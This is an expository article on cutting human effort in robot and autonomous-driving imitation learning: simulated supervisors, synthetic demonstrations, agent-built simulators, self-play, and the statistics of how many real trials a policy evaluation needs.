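A trained network can respond within one step, or a tenth of a second, while a person needs longer to notice a problem and take the wheel. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres during a one-second delay. A method that calls the expert at the last moment can therefore work well with a network but be useless with a person. Researchers could make a simulated expert more realistic by delaying its takeovers by a second or more.

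Delays can also change which method looks best. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Visual Gym*, tested AI assistants that guide a simulated person through cooking and other tasks. When every assistant had the same short response time, the best one got the person through 60.9% of the cooking tasks in time. With real response times, its rate fell to 33.1%, and another assistant did best with 42.7%, up from 40.7%. These delays came from the assistants, not the person, but a ranking of gates that ignores human delay could be wrong in the same way.

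Fatigue is harder to simulate. Correcting a jittery car exhausted the participants in Peng and colleagues' study, but a network would have kept correcting it without any sign of a problem.

Some researchers represent human inconsistency by adding random errors. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that each person has a skill level $\rho$ between 0 and 1, which can vary with the situation. For a choice among $N$ actions, the probability that the person takes action $a$ in situation $s$ is

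$$\rho\,\pi^{*}(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho}{N},$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the ideal policy. If there are four possible actions, one of them is clearly right and $\rho$ is 0.8, the person chooses it 85% of the time and each wrong action 5% of the time. This assumption is useful for learning from people of mixed ability. The method estimates everyone's skill from the demonstrations alone, and it did better than its rivals in 21 of 23 settings.

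This model is less convincing as a description of human mistakes. Its errors are equally likely in every direction and tend to cancel out over many demonstrations, whereas more data from a driver who always steers late only reinforces the error.

A simulated person can also match real people's average performance without making the same types of mistakes. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) compares real demonstrations with synthetic ones that contain random errors. On a driving task at an intersection, the average reward was 12.3 for people and 13.1 for the synthetic data. On a pole-balancing task, it was 30.3 for people and 26.6 for the synthetic data. The paper warns that synthetic data may never capture the types of mistakes real users make, and it treats tests with people as essential.

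People also take over for reasons other than a wrong action. In the supervised trips at the start of AIM's training, the network took over whenever the learner's action differed from its own by more than a set amount. Peng and colleagues asked their participants to intervene if the car seemed to be in danger, broke a traffic rule or did anything they would not have done themselves. A supervisor may take over from a car that is driving correctly out of nervousness, or let a clumsy manoeuvre finish out of patience.

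### Checking simulated teachers against people

A simulated teacher can be useful without being realistic in every respect. For choosing a learning method, it mainly has to produce the same ranking of methods as human teachers would. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this directly on simulated robot tasks.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' simulated person intervenes based on the robot's recent progress. Let $V(s_t)$ be an estimate of how close the robot is to success at time $t$. If this estimate has risen by less than $\delta$ over the last $k$ steps, the simulated person intervenes with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise with a lower probability $\beta$. Teegavarapu and colleagues chose $k$ and $\delta$ to fit recordings of eight people who supervised 24 training runs. To make the simulated corrections imperfect too, they took them from a partly trained policy that succeeded in about 50–70%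 of attempts.

They then ranked six learning methods by final success with three kinds of simulated person. One used the progress rule, another intervened when the robot's current action was poor, and the third intervened at random, but as often as real people did. Four real people also trained robots with all six methods on two tasks, 48 runs in total. The progress rule put the methods in the same order as the real people did, and the other two matched the real people's order less closely.

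Six methods can be ranked in 720 different orders, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. But swapping two neighbouring methods would be enough to break it, lowering the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. With real people, two of the methods failed to learn anything useful in the time available, so the order of those two means little. The test also compares only the order of the methods, and a simulated person could reproduce that order but still give badly wrong estimates of how much human time each method takes.

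The progress rule also has practical limits. The estimate $V$ came from a policy that had already learned the task by reinforcement learning, so a team can't use the rule in this form on a task that no policy can yet do. The rule may also be wrong for driving, because people take over from a car based on what is about to happen, even if it is making good progress towards its destination, whereas they wait to see whether a robot arm that keeps missing an object will recover.

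Other researchers model the person as part of the learning method. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) describe mathematically how interventions occur, so the robot can learn from moments when the person does nothing as well as from corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues explain that this model accounts for what the person would do and what the person expects the robot to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the method in simulation and with real participants.

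Zheng and colleagues compared the behaviour of 45 people in the cooking simulator with that of simulated users, which were large AI models told to play people with different levels of skill, trust and patience. The simulated users were close to real people in how often they asked for guidance (a similarity of 0.98) and how often they disagreed with the assistant (0.88). The similarity was only 0.05 for how often they spoke and how readily they responded, because they talked far more than real people. Zheng and colleagues suspect this happened because the program kept asking the simulated users whether they wanted to speak. A simulated supervisor might likewise take over too often if the program asks it at every step whether to intervene.

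Such checks also take human time. Teegavarapu and colleagues needed 72 runs with real people, 24 to fit the progress rule and 48 to test it. Because the 48 test runs already compare the six methods, the simulated person saves human effort only if researchers reuse it for many later comparisons. Each new task or control device may require another check.

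## How can fewer demonstrations go further?

Training an expert model usually takes a simulator, a reward and a lot of computation. A team can instead record a few demonstrations from a human expert and get the remaining data another way, for instance with a program that adapts a recorded movement to new positions or adds mistakes and corrections to it. These methods save recording time but require other work, such as building a simulator or checking the results.

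### Moving a demonstration to new places

Suppose a person has shown a robot arm how to pick up a mug and hang it on a rack. If the mug later stands 20 cm further to the left, the demonstration is still useful, because the gripper should move in the same way relative to the mug. MimicGen, a system from 2023, uses this fact to generate demonstrations in simulation:

1. Cut the human demonstration into segments that each concern one object, such as grasping the mug and hanging it on the rack.
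2. Put the objects in new positions.
3. Shift and rotate each segment so that the gripper moves relative to the object exactly as before.
4. Join the segments with straight movements.
5. Run the result in the simulator and keep the recording if the task succeeds.

*MESA* (2026), a framework for testing how well robots generalise, gives the formula for step 3. Let $T_o$ be the position and orientation of the object in the demonstration and $T_e$ those of the gripper. Then

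$$T_e^{\text{new}}=T_o^{\text{new}}\,T_o^{-1}\,T_e.$$

The product $T_o^{-1}T_e$ is the gripper's pose relative to the object, and multiplying by $T_o^{\text{new}}$ gives the corresponding gripper pose for the object's new pose. If the person gripped the mug from its right and the mug has since been turned a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the gripper now approaches from the far side.

Gao and colleagues report that MimicGen generated more than 50,000 demonstrations of 18 tasks from about 200 human ones, and a version for two-armed robots generated 21,000 from 60. If each demonstration lasted 17 seconds, as in Cowling's experiment, a person could record 200 in under an hour but would need 236 hours to record 50,000.

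The generated recordings are less useful than the same number of human ones because they repeat the strategies of the originals. Discarding failed attempts also leaves fewer examples of the layouts that are hardest for the method. On some tasks, the method fails altogether. *MESA* dropped tasks on which fewer than 10% of the generated attempts succeeded, and still needed 1,125 human demonstrations for 80 one-armed tasks, or about 14 each.

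A low success rate matters little in a simulator, because attempts use only computing time. At a 10% success rate, 1,000 usable recordings require about 10,000 attempts. On a real robot, with 17 seconds per attempt and a 20-second reset, those attempts would take about 103 hours.

Generating demonstrations replaces demonstrators' time mainly with engineering work. *HumanoidMimicGen* (2026), which generates demonstrations for robots that walk and handle objects, still requires people to mark the segments, specify which must come first, build the simulated scenes and define success. Its generated data improved a real humanoid's performance when combined with a limited number of real demonstrations. But the robot can only repeat the order of steps it was given, and objects of the same kind must have similar shapes.

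Soft objects need a different calculation. When a towel crumples, its corners move relative to one another, so no single shift and rotation fits the whole towel. *SoftMimicGen* (2026) therefore bends the recorded movement to follow the change in the object's shape.

Newer methods start from a single demonstration. *OneDemo* (2026) uses reinforcement learning in simulation to learn how to edit one recording for new layouts. Its generated data covered about as wide a range of layouts as data from the two-armed MimicGen, but the movements were less varied. The researchers chose a recording from an existing dataset that they could replay reliably, so the count of one demonstration excludes the work of getting a good one.

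The person giving the demonstration need not operate a robot. *Scaling Single Human Demonstrations for Imitation Learning using Generative Foundational Models* (2026) sets up a simulator from one demonstration that a person gives with their own hands, then collects robot demonstrations there automatically. *Real2Render2Real* (2025) needs ten minutes of preparation before it can generate data. Adding graphics processors then speeds up data generation, as adding operators would speed up teleoperation. Zhang and colleagues point out that its results depend heavily on how accurately the computer reconstructs the objects and tracks their movement.

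### An assistant made from one demonstration

Easy-IIL, a method by Zhang and colleagues, adapts a demonstration to new object positions on the real robot, without a simulator. A person records the task once and marks which parts of the movement take place in open space and which take place close to an object. Existing vision models then find the object in a new camera image and calculate how far it has moved and turned. The computer shifts the recorded movement to match and plans a new path through the open space. The resulting assistant can usually do the task by itself.

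The assistant records nine more demonstrations, and the learner trains on all ten. The assistant and the learner then share control over four rounds of five attempts, with control assigned at random every eight actions. The assistant's chance of getting control is 70% in the first round, then 49%, 34% and 24%. The assistant always takes over close to an object, where a small error can ruin the attempt. The person watches throughout and steps in only when the task is about to fail. The learner trains on the actions of the assistant and the person, but not on its own actions.

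Zhang and colleagues compared Easy-IIL with HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius, another human-gated method that weights parts of the data differently. Average success rates differed by less than four percentage points, both in simulation and on a real robot arm, even though people performed far fewer of the actions with Easy-IIL.

In the initial recordings of the two simulated tasks, people supplied 4.6% and 2.8% of the actions. People supplied every action in one recording in ten, so either that recording was much shorter than the others or the percentages exclude it.

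It is less clear that the trained policy was worth the trouble, because the assistant was already good. In a further test with one participant, the success rates were:

| | Basketball through a hoop | Chicken leg in a saucepan |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 91.7% | 88.9% |
| Policy trained on 30 recordings | 90.0% | 86.1% |
| Policy trained on 50 recordings | 95.6% | 90.6% |
| Policy trained on 80 recordings | 97.8% | 94.4% |

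With the 30 recordings used in the main experiment, the policy still performed worse than the assistant. It outperformed the assistant by about six points only after the person had watched 80 recordings. Easy-IIL saves operating time, but the time spent watching grows with every recording, as in other human-gated methods.

The single demonstration worked only because the vision models had already learned from large amounts of other data. But earlier training alone does not explain the result, because when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, the large pretrained robot policy, on one demonstration, it succeeded in 22% of basketball attempts and 14% of chicken attempts.

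### Adding mistakes to demonstrations

Moving a demonstration to a new place does not show the learner how to recover from a mistake, which experts seldom have to do.

A computer can create the mistakes by adding errors to the controls while the expert demonstrates. Suppose a driver holds the wheel straight and the computer adds three degrees to the right. The car drifts, and the driver steers left. The computer stores the driver's command without the added error, so the training data pairs an image from a drifting car with steering that corrects the drift. Unlike in DAgger, the expert stays in control the whole time.

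Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) developed this idea in *DART*. If the added errors are too small, the recordings contain little that is new, but if they are too large, the expert spends the session recovering from situations the learner would never reach. DART therefore estimates the size of the trained policy's errors and adds errors of about that size. On a simulated humanoid, the disturbances lowered the expert's score during data collection by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran during training scored 80% below the expert. When people taught a real robot to grasp objects in a cluttered scene, DART performed 62% better on average than behaviour cloning.

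Having the computer deliberately steer the car off course while the expert drives can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but each one is harder to give because the expert has to work against the controls. The method would also be unsafe in traffic.

Engineers can add the error to a driving recording afterwards. Pomerleau did this with camera images in the 1990s, and Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale did it with whole trajectories in *ChauffeurNet* (2019). Their policy's input was a drawing of the road from above, which a computer can easily redraw from any position. The method takes a few seconds of recorded driving, moves the car sideways and turns it slightly at the midpoint, and fits a smooth curve from the original start through the new midpoint to the original end. The second half of the curve is an example of returning to the lane that no driver had to demonstrate.

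An invented recovery path may pass through a parked car, because no driver drove it. Bansal and colleagues therefore added training penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, which required engineers to specify part of what good driving means. They trained the policy on about 60 days of continuous human driving, which would cost about $36,000 in wages at $25 an hour, and eventually ran it in a real car. The invented paths added examples of recovery that the recorded driving lacked, but the policy still needed the recorded driving.

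Du (2022) objects in *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field* that engineers must choose the size and type of these disturbances from experience. Retraining on more data with disturbances also does not target the situations where a policy is weak.

### Instructions from people who are not experts

A person who drives badly in a simulator may still know how to drive well. InterPReT, a method that Zhu and colleagues tested on a simulated racing car, lets the teacher put some of that knowledge into words. Given instructions such as "slow down before turns", a language model picks out the relevant quantities, describes a strategy in English, plans how the quantities depend on one another and writes the policy as a short program. The demonstrations determine the values of the program's adjustable numbers.

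One such policy might keep the car at a target speed by setting the accelerator to 0.01 times the difference between the target and current speeds. If the target is 60 and the current speed is 40, the accelerator setting is 0.2. Training can adjust the target and the factor of 0.01, but it cannot make the accelerator depend on something irrelevant that happened to correlate with it in the recordings. An ordinary neural network can learn such coincidental correlations, especially from an unskilled driver's recordings.

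People wrote about 55 tokens of instructions on average, or roughly 40 words. Their policies did about as well on the familiar track as those of people who could only demonstrate, and better on unfamiliar tracks. This lead held when the policies started from awkward positions (8.5 points) and when the computer disturbed the controls (11.0 points), on a scale where a typical policy scored about 50. Policies that the language model structured without the instructions did worse in every condition.

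The 44% saving in demonstration data seems to have been only about three minutes of driving on average. People who gave instructions used an average of 5,455 units, and the other group used 9,699. The units appear to be time steps, and the simulator runs 25 of them a second, so the averages would be 3.6 and 6.5 minutes. The stronger argument for the method is that untrained people produced more robust policies with it.

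InterPReT also needs numerical input. The simulator supplied the car's speed and the track's position as numbers, but a real car would need a separate system to extract them from camera images. Zhu and colleagues did not test the method on a physical machine. Instructions also cannot make the policy perform better than its teacher. If the teacher says "go fast" but drives slowly, the policy treats that slow speed as fast.

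### Agents that build the practice world

Many of the methods above save the expert's time but require engineers to build a simulator, mark segments or design a reward. Since 2026, researchers have given much of this work to AI agents that write and run their own code.

*Real2Worlds2Real* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent based on GPT-6 Astra images or video of a real scene and a description of the task. The agent writes code to reconstruct the scene in a simulator, then compares the simulated images with the real ones and corrects the differences. It also tests whether objects move, touch and bend as they should. It can produce variants of the finished scene with different objects, layouts and lighting. The agent then chooses how to generate data and train a policy, and uses failures in simulation to decide what to do next.

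To test the simulators, Gu and colleagues trained policies for five real tasks, including inserting a peg and screwing on a bottle cap. Every policy started from 60 real demonstrations per task. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network to make small corrections to the first policy's actions. The amount of this training was always the same, but where it took place varied. They ran each policy 30 times per task on a real robot with dexterous hands.

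| Where the robot practised | Successes in 150 real runs |
|---|---|
| No practice, demonstrations only | 79 |
| In simulators built by SimFoundry, an earlier system | 90 |
| In simulators built by PolaRiS, an earlier system | 97 |
| On the real robot | 127 |
| In the agent's simulators | 137 |

Practice in the agent's simulators led to ten more successes than practice on the real robot. That difference could be chance, but practice in the simulators was clearly not much worse. The poor result with SimFoundry shows how much accuracy matters. SimFoundry reconstructed a set of gears without teeth and with the wrong spacing between the shafts, so what the robot learned there was useless on the real gears.

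The agent saved real-world practice, along with its resets and supervision, but each task still took 60 demonstrations. Another experiment suggests that a team could get more from its demonstrations by spreading them over more environments. Gu and colleagues trained a cup-stacking policy on 1,000 generated demonstrations spread over 10 to 1,000 simulated worlds. The more worlds they used, the better the policy did in 100 unfamiliar simulated scenes. When they kept the worlds fixed and added demonstrations, success rose at first and then levelled off.

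The main new cost is computing. For a scene in which a robot cuts a lemon, the agent used 28.1 million tokens, or 13.9 million when it could reuse procedures saved from related scenes. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that is about $140 or $70. An hour of usable teleoperation at the busy Chinese station in the earlier estimate costs more than $100, so a simulated scene that yields thousands of recordings is cheap by comparison. This comparison leaves out the computing for training and any time a person spends checking that the simulator is right.

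Some developers say they need no real demonstrations. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) reports that robots learned complex manipulation without any real-world training data and then worked for hours at a time. These are early results reported by the company about its own proprietary technology, and the method still starts by reconstructing a real task.

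Agents can also support training on real robots. In NVIDIA's *ENPIRE*, coding agents write the programs that reset the workspace, judge the result and improve the policy. A group of eight robots reached success rates of up to 99%, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*. People still gave feedback while the agents set up the safety limits, the resets and the checks for success. This feedback took few hours, but a mistake in one of these checks would affect every later attempt.

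### What an agent learns from a demonstration

*Encore* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what demonstrations add when an agent can work out a task by trial and error. Coding agents received three demonstrations, one or none. They examined the images, gripper movements and recorded path in any demonstrations they had, then wrote a program to control the robot, tried it on practice layouts and revised it. They did not train a network on the demonstrations, and the finished program ran without the agent.

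LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks, had clear instructions but changed the layout or the goal. In RoboDojo, another set, the instructions often left out the goal. For example, one instruction was "build a tower", but the simulator accepted only one particular tower.

| Demonstrations | Successes on LIBERO-PRO, 3,000 runs | Successes on ten RoboDojo tasks, 450 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 2,889 | 95 |
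| One | 2,791 | 40 |
| None | 2,846 | 0 |

On the clearly described tasks, demonstrations made almost no difference to the final result. Agents given one demonstration did slightly worse than agents given none, probably by chance, since each agent developed its program only once. Demonstrations did lead to better first programs, which worked at least once on 29 of the 60 tasks with three demonstrations and on one task with none. But reading the demonstrations took time, so the agents needed about half an hour per task either way.

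On the vaguely described tasks, agents needed the demonstrations to know what to build, though they could handle the blocks without them. A longer instruction might have given them the same information more cheaply than a recording.

A demonstration can also supply a technique that an agent would not find on its own. When asked to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet, an agent without demonstrations wrote 33 versions of its program, concluded that the gripper could not engage the handle, and failed all 50 test runs. In the demonstrations, which showed a different drawer, the person pressed down on the handle while pulling. The agent given these demonstrations copied the technique and succeeded in all 50 runs. On another task, however, the agent with demonstrations gave up early and failed every run, while the one without them kept searching and succeeded in every run.

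Kang and colleagues also tried two tasks on a real two-armed robot, with five demonstrations each, and the programs succeeded in nine of ten runs on each. But on six simulated tasks that need precise contact, such as inserting a key and plugging in a charger, no program ever succeeded, with or without demonstrations.

These results suggest asking the expert only when the agent is stuck or the goal is unclear. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) takes this approach, combining demonstrations on request with simulation on demand. However, the agent would have to detect that it is stuck, and the agent at the bottom drawer instead concluded that the task was impossible.

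### Harder traffic from old recordings

Driving already has plenty of ordinary recordings, so the problem is to get more out of them. Du uses recordings of human drivers as an expert that a program can consult at any time. In each training example, the current policy drives for several steps and strays from the recorded route. Training then penalises the distance between the policy's path from there and the human driver's path, so the policy learns to return to the route. This resembles DAgger, but nobody has to supply new labels.

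The approach works only for short stretches, because a recording shows where the driver went but not what the driver would have done from a different position or after other cars had reacted.

Du trained a driving policy in 30 hours on one laptop graphics processor. Urban Driver, the earlier system that Du adapted, took 30 hours on 32 data-centre processors. In 2,500 simulated scenes of four seconds each, Du's policy had two collisions and Urban Driver had four. Both policies learned from the same set of human driving, so Du reduced the computing by a factor of more than 30 but not the number of demonstrations. The reduction came from describing each path by a few coefficients of a smooth curve instead of a long list of points.

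Du's method for generating dangerous scenes saves expert work, because people would otherwise design the scenes by hand. It starts from recorded traffic and keeps the paths of the nearby cars but changes their speeds. A model of human driving controls each car, with either cautious or aggressive settings. The model estimates the risk a driver perceives from the obstacles ahead and keeps it below a threshold. With five nearby cars, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of settings. The program tries them all and keeps the one that brings the cars closest together and causes the most accidents.

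In these scenes, the policy reacted too little when another car approached from behind, a weakness that ordinary recordings had mostly hidden. Du used the same model of human driving to alter the recorded demonstrations so that the car sped up in such situations, and retrained the policy for two hours.

| In 1,250 generated scenes | Urban Driver | Du's policy | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
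| Collisions | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Strayed more than 4 m from the recorded route | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Events with high perceived risk | 71 | 60 | 111 |

The fall from eight collisions to five is too small to rule out chance. The number of high-risk events nearly doubled, because the retrained policy drove closer to the car in front. Du points out that the policy never hit that car, but all the tests were in simulation and the 1,250 scenes together last only 83 minutes. No expert drove or labelled anything in this cycle, but a person still had to notice the weakness, choose the remedy and judge whether the new behaviour was acceptable.

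### Learning to drive without human driving

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used no human driving data. In their simulator, GIGAFLOW, copies of one policy control all the road users and learn from the shared traffic by reinforcement learning. This method is called *self-play*, and programs have also used it to learn board games. The reward is positive for reaching a destination and negative for collisions and other violations. Its weights vary from car to car, which produces both cautious and aggressive drivers. As the policy improves, the surrounding traffic improves too, and awkward encounters arise without anyone designing them.

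One driving policy was trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, without any examples of human driving. It set new records on three driving benchmarks, including tests on recorded traffic with human drivers. Human drivers averaging 50 km/h would need 32 million hours to cover the same distance, which would cost $800 million at $25 an hour. One computer with eight graphics processors can simulate 42 years of driving in an hour.

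People still had to build the simulator and choose the reward. If they make a mistake in either, the policy can learn behavior that no human driver would have demonstrated. Like the privileged experts in CARLA, the policy also receives exact positions, so a real car would need a perception system, which would need its own training data.

In GIGAFLOW, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but the other road users were copies of itself. It had learned to handle the mistakes those copies make, but a drunk driver or a child chasing a ball may do something none of them ever did.

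## How many trials does it take to evaluate a policy?

GIGAFLOW could measure a rate as low as one incident in 17.5 years of driving because simulated driving costs very little. Every trial on a real robot takes a person's time, because someone has to put the objects back, stand ready to stop the robot before it damages something, and decide whether the run succeeded.

In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui et al., 2026), each run of a robot arm on a short tabletop task took about a minute, including setting up the next scene. At that rate, the 2,331 runs across three tasks would have taken about 39 hours. The operator also had to judge the runs with some care, noting details such as whether the gripper had come within 10 cm or 5 cm of a block.

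Most robotics studies report success rates from only 20–40 real-world trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025).

### What 20 trials can show

Suppose a policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. Its measured success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 68% to 99%. At the lower end of that range, a policy would still get 18 or more successes by luck about once in 40 such tests. More trials narrow the range slowly:

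| Successes | 95% interval for the true rate | Time at two minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 68–99% | 40 minutes |
| 45 of 50 | 78–97% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 90 of 100 | 82–95% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88–92% | 33 hours |

For a dangerous task, the developer has to show that failures are rare. If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the others, it gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The developer can rule out a failure rate of $p$ with 95% confidence once this probability is 0.05 or less, which requires

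$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

At 95% confidence, twenty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%. To show at the same confidence that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 trials, the developer needs 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 100 hours at two minutes each.

Good policies often fail this test. A policy that fails on average once in 2,000 trials has half the permitted failure rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. A developer can plan to allow one failure, but the test then takes about 4,740 trials, or 158 hours.

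The result also applies only to the version tested. Interactive methods such as DAgger retrain the policy after every round, so strictly speaking each retrained policy needs its own 2,995 trials. A developer can afford that many trials only for the final version, if at all, and needs cheaper ways to compare the earlier ones.

### How many miles a car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to cars, using the US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives a minimum test distance of 275 million miles, which the cars must cover without anyone dying in a crash. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this.

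Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance for cars that do have crashes:

| To show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| That the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| That the rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

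The second row follows from the fact that the relative uncertainty of a count of $x$ random events is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$. An uncertainty of 20% requires 96 deaths, which at the human rate take 8.8 billion miles. The third row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda_1$ the car's lower rate, the distance is

$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2.$$

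If the cars caused 5% fewer deaths instead of 20%, the distance needed to show the improvement would rise from 11 billion to 215 billion miles. With 80% fewer deaths, a fleet that drove 580 million miles would have an 87% chance of recording at most two deaths, few enough to rule out the human death rate.

### What fleets have driven since

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. The project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and its safety page lists 271.3 million by the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would have passed 275 million in July.

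That milestone doesn't settle the question about deaths, because the 275 million miles must be free of them. Waymo's published comparison combines deaths and serious injuries. The cars had 95% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. Three is a small count, but if the human figure is right, allowing for chance gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

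The human crash rate is harder to establish. Waymo takes it from police records for the same cities, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the districts where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also allows for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. The result is 82% fewer injury crashes, or about 74% fewer without that allowance. In an analysis of the first 56.7 million miles, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

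The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The 68% figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

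This check took a lot of expert work because, until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even scrapes that a private driver would ignore. After removing hundreds of duplicate records, the researchers judged 736 crashes one by one and decided that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them. *Rise of the machines*, the paper on this study, calls the method unsustainable as fleets grow. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

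Waymo gathered this evidence while its cars were already carrying passengers, as Kalra and Paddock had expected. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no fleet could drive far enough before release, and they recommended pilot studies, simulation and rules that change as evidence comes in. The 271 million miles also span several years, and the software has presumably changed many times in that period, so the miles are better evidence about the service as a whole than about the current software.

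### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

During development, testers usually want to know which of two policies is better. A fixed test of 50 runs per policy wastes time if the answer is obvious after ten. But a tester who repeats an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every run, and stops at the first significant result, will report false differences far more than 5% of the time.

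Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a test that allows the tester to check after every run. It keeps a running measure of evidence, $E$, which starts at 1. Each policy runs once, each run gets a score $r$ between 0 and 1, and the evidence becomes

$$E_{\text{new}}=E_{\text{old}}\,\bigl(1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new policy}}-r_{\text{old policy}})\bigr).$$

Testing stops when $E$ reaches 20. If the new policy is no better than the old one, $E$ does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The number $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each result counts, and the method adjusts it using only earlier runs.

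With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, for example, a pair of runs in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. If both succeed or both fail, the evidence stays the same. Eight wins in a row for the new policy would end the test, since $1.5^8$ is about 26.

Snyder and colleagues applied the method to recorded runs from an earlier study that compared two policies on five real-robot tasks and five simulated ones. They also tried scoring partial progress, such as the share of subtasks completed, instead of only success or failure.

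| Total runs of both policies | Fixed number | Stopping early, success or failure | Stopping early, progress scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

The success-or-failure column gives results for the best earlier method of this kind. On the real robot, progress scores and early stopping together reduced the number of runs by 43%, which saved about seven hours at two minutes per run. The saving depends on how much the policies differ. One simulated task needed ten runs per policy, while in another, 200 were not enough to reach a decision.

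Progress scores can also rank a dangerous policy above a safer one. Suppose one policy always gets 90% of the way through a task and then stops safely. Another completes the task in 95% of runs and injures somebody in the other 5%. If an injury counts as zero progress, the second policy has the higher average, 0.95 against 0.90. The test is valid only if the runs are independent and the conditions stay the same, so a gripper that wears out during the day can distort the result.

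### Combining simulated and real runs

A simulator can run a policy thousands of times with nobody present, but its results may be consistently too good or too bad. Badithela and colleagues correct for this by repeating a small number of the simulated tests on the real robot. With $n$ tests done both ways and $N$ done only in simulation, their estimate of the real score is

$$\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}\text{sim}_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{real}_i-\text{sim}_i).$$

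If the policy averages 0.70 over all the simulated tests, but scores 0.08 lower in reality on the paired ones, the estimate is 0.62.

In one study, a policy learned from 200 demonstrations to put a toy tomato on a plate and was then tested on other objects. Testing 60 objects both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more only in simulation, gave a 90% confidence interval 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real tests alone. The simulator reduced the real testing needed for an interval that narrow by over 25%. For a second policy, a version of the pretrained model π0, the reduction was a little over 20%.

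The method does not reduce the number of real tests needed when the simulator cannot predict which ones will go badly. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72 for the tomato policy and 0.59 for π0. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest starting position for π0, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the advantage disappeared. Extra simulated tests could not restore it, because the uncertainty came from the differences between paired simulated and real results. Even with that position included, the interval for π0 stopped shrinking after at most 5,000 extra simulated tests.

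Preparing the simulator may also take more work than it saves. Badithela and colleagues had to make 3D models of about 120 objects, scan the background, align the simulated robot's position with the real one by hand and tune the lighting. In the tomato experiment, each object took five real runs, so a 25% saving is about 20 objects or 100 runs, which take little more than three hours at two minutes each. The simulator saves work overall only if the team reuses it for many policies. AI agents that build simulators, like the one Gu and colleagues developed, could reduce the preparation, but people would still have to carry out the paired real runs.

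The guarantee also requires the extra simulated objects to come from the same population as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues could meet this condition only approximately, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. They took the extra objects from an existing digital collection and removed those that had no counterpart among the real ones.

### Choosing the most informative tests

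An average success rate can hide the fact that a policy nearly always fails in one corner of the table. Liao and colleagues wanted to predict how well a policy would do under every combination of object position, table height and camera position. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the policy under 30 randomly chosen combinations.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score for every other combination and how uncertain each prediction is.
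3. Run the policy under the combination that should teach the model most.
4. Update the model and repeat until the budget of 100 runs is used up.

To check the predictions, the researchers had already run the policy under every combination of conditions the arm could reach, 723 or 804 per task. Choosing the tests this way typically took 60–80 runs to match the accuracy of 100 random tests. In the full results, object position mattered most and table height least. The policy still did much worse on the lowest table than on the highest, although it had learned from equal numbers of demonstrations at both heights, so the developers know which height to investigate first.

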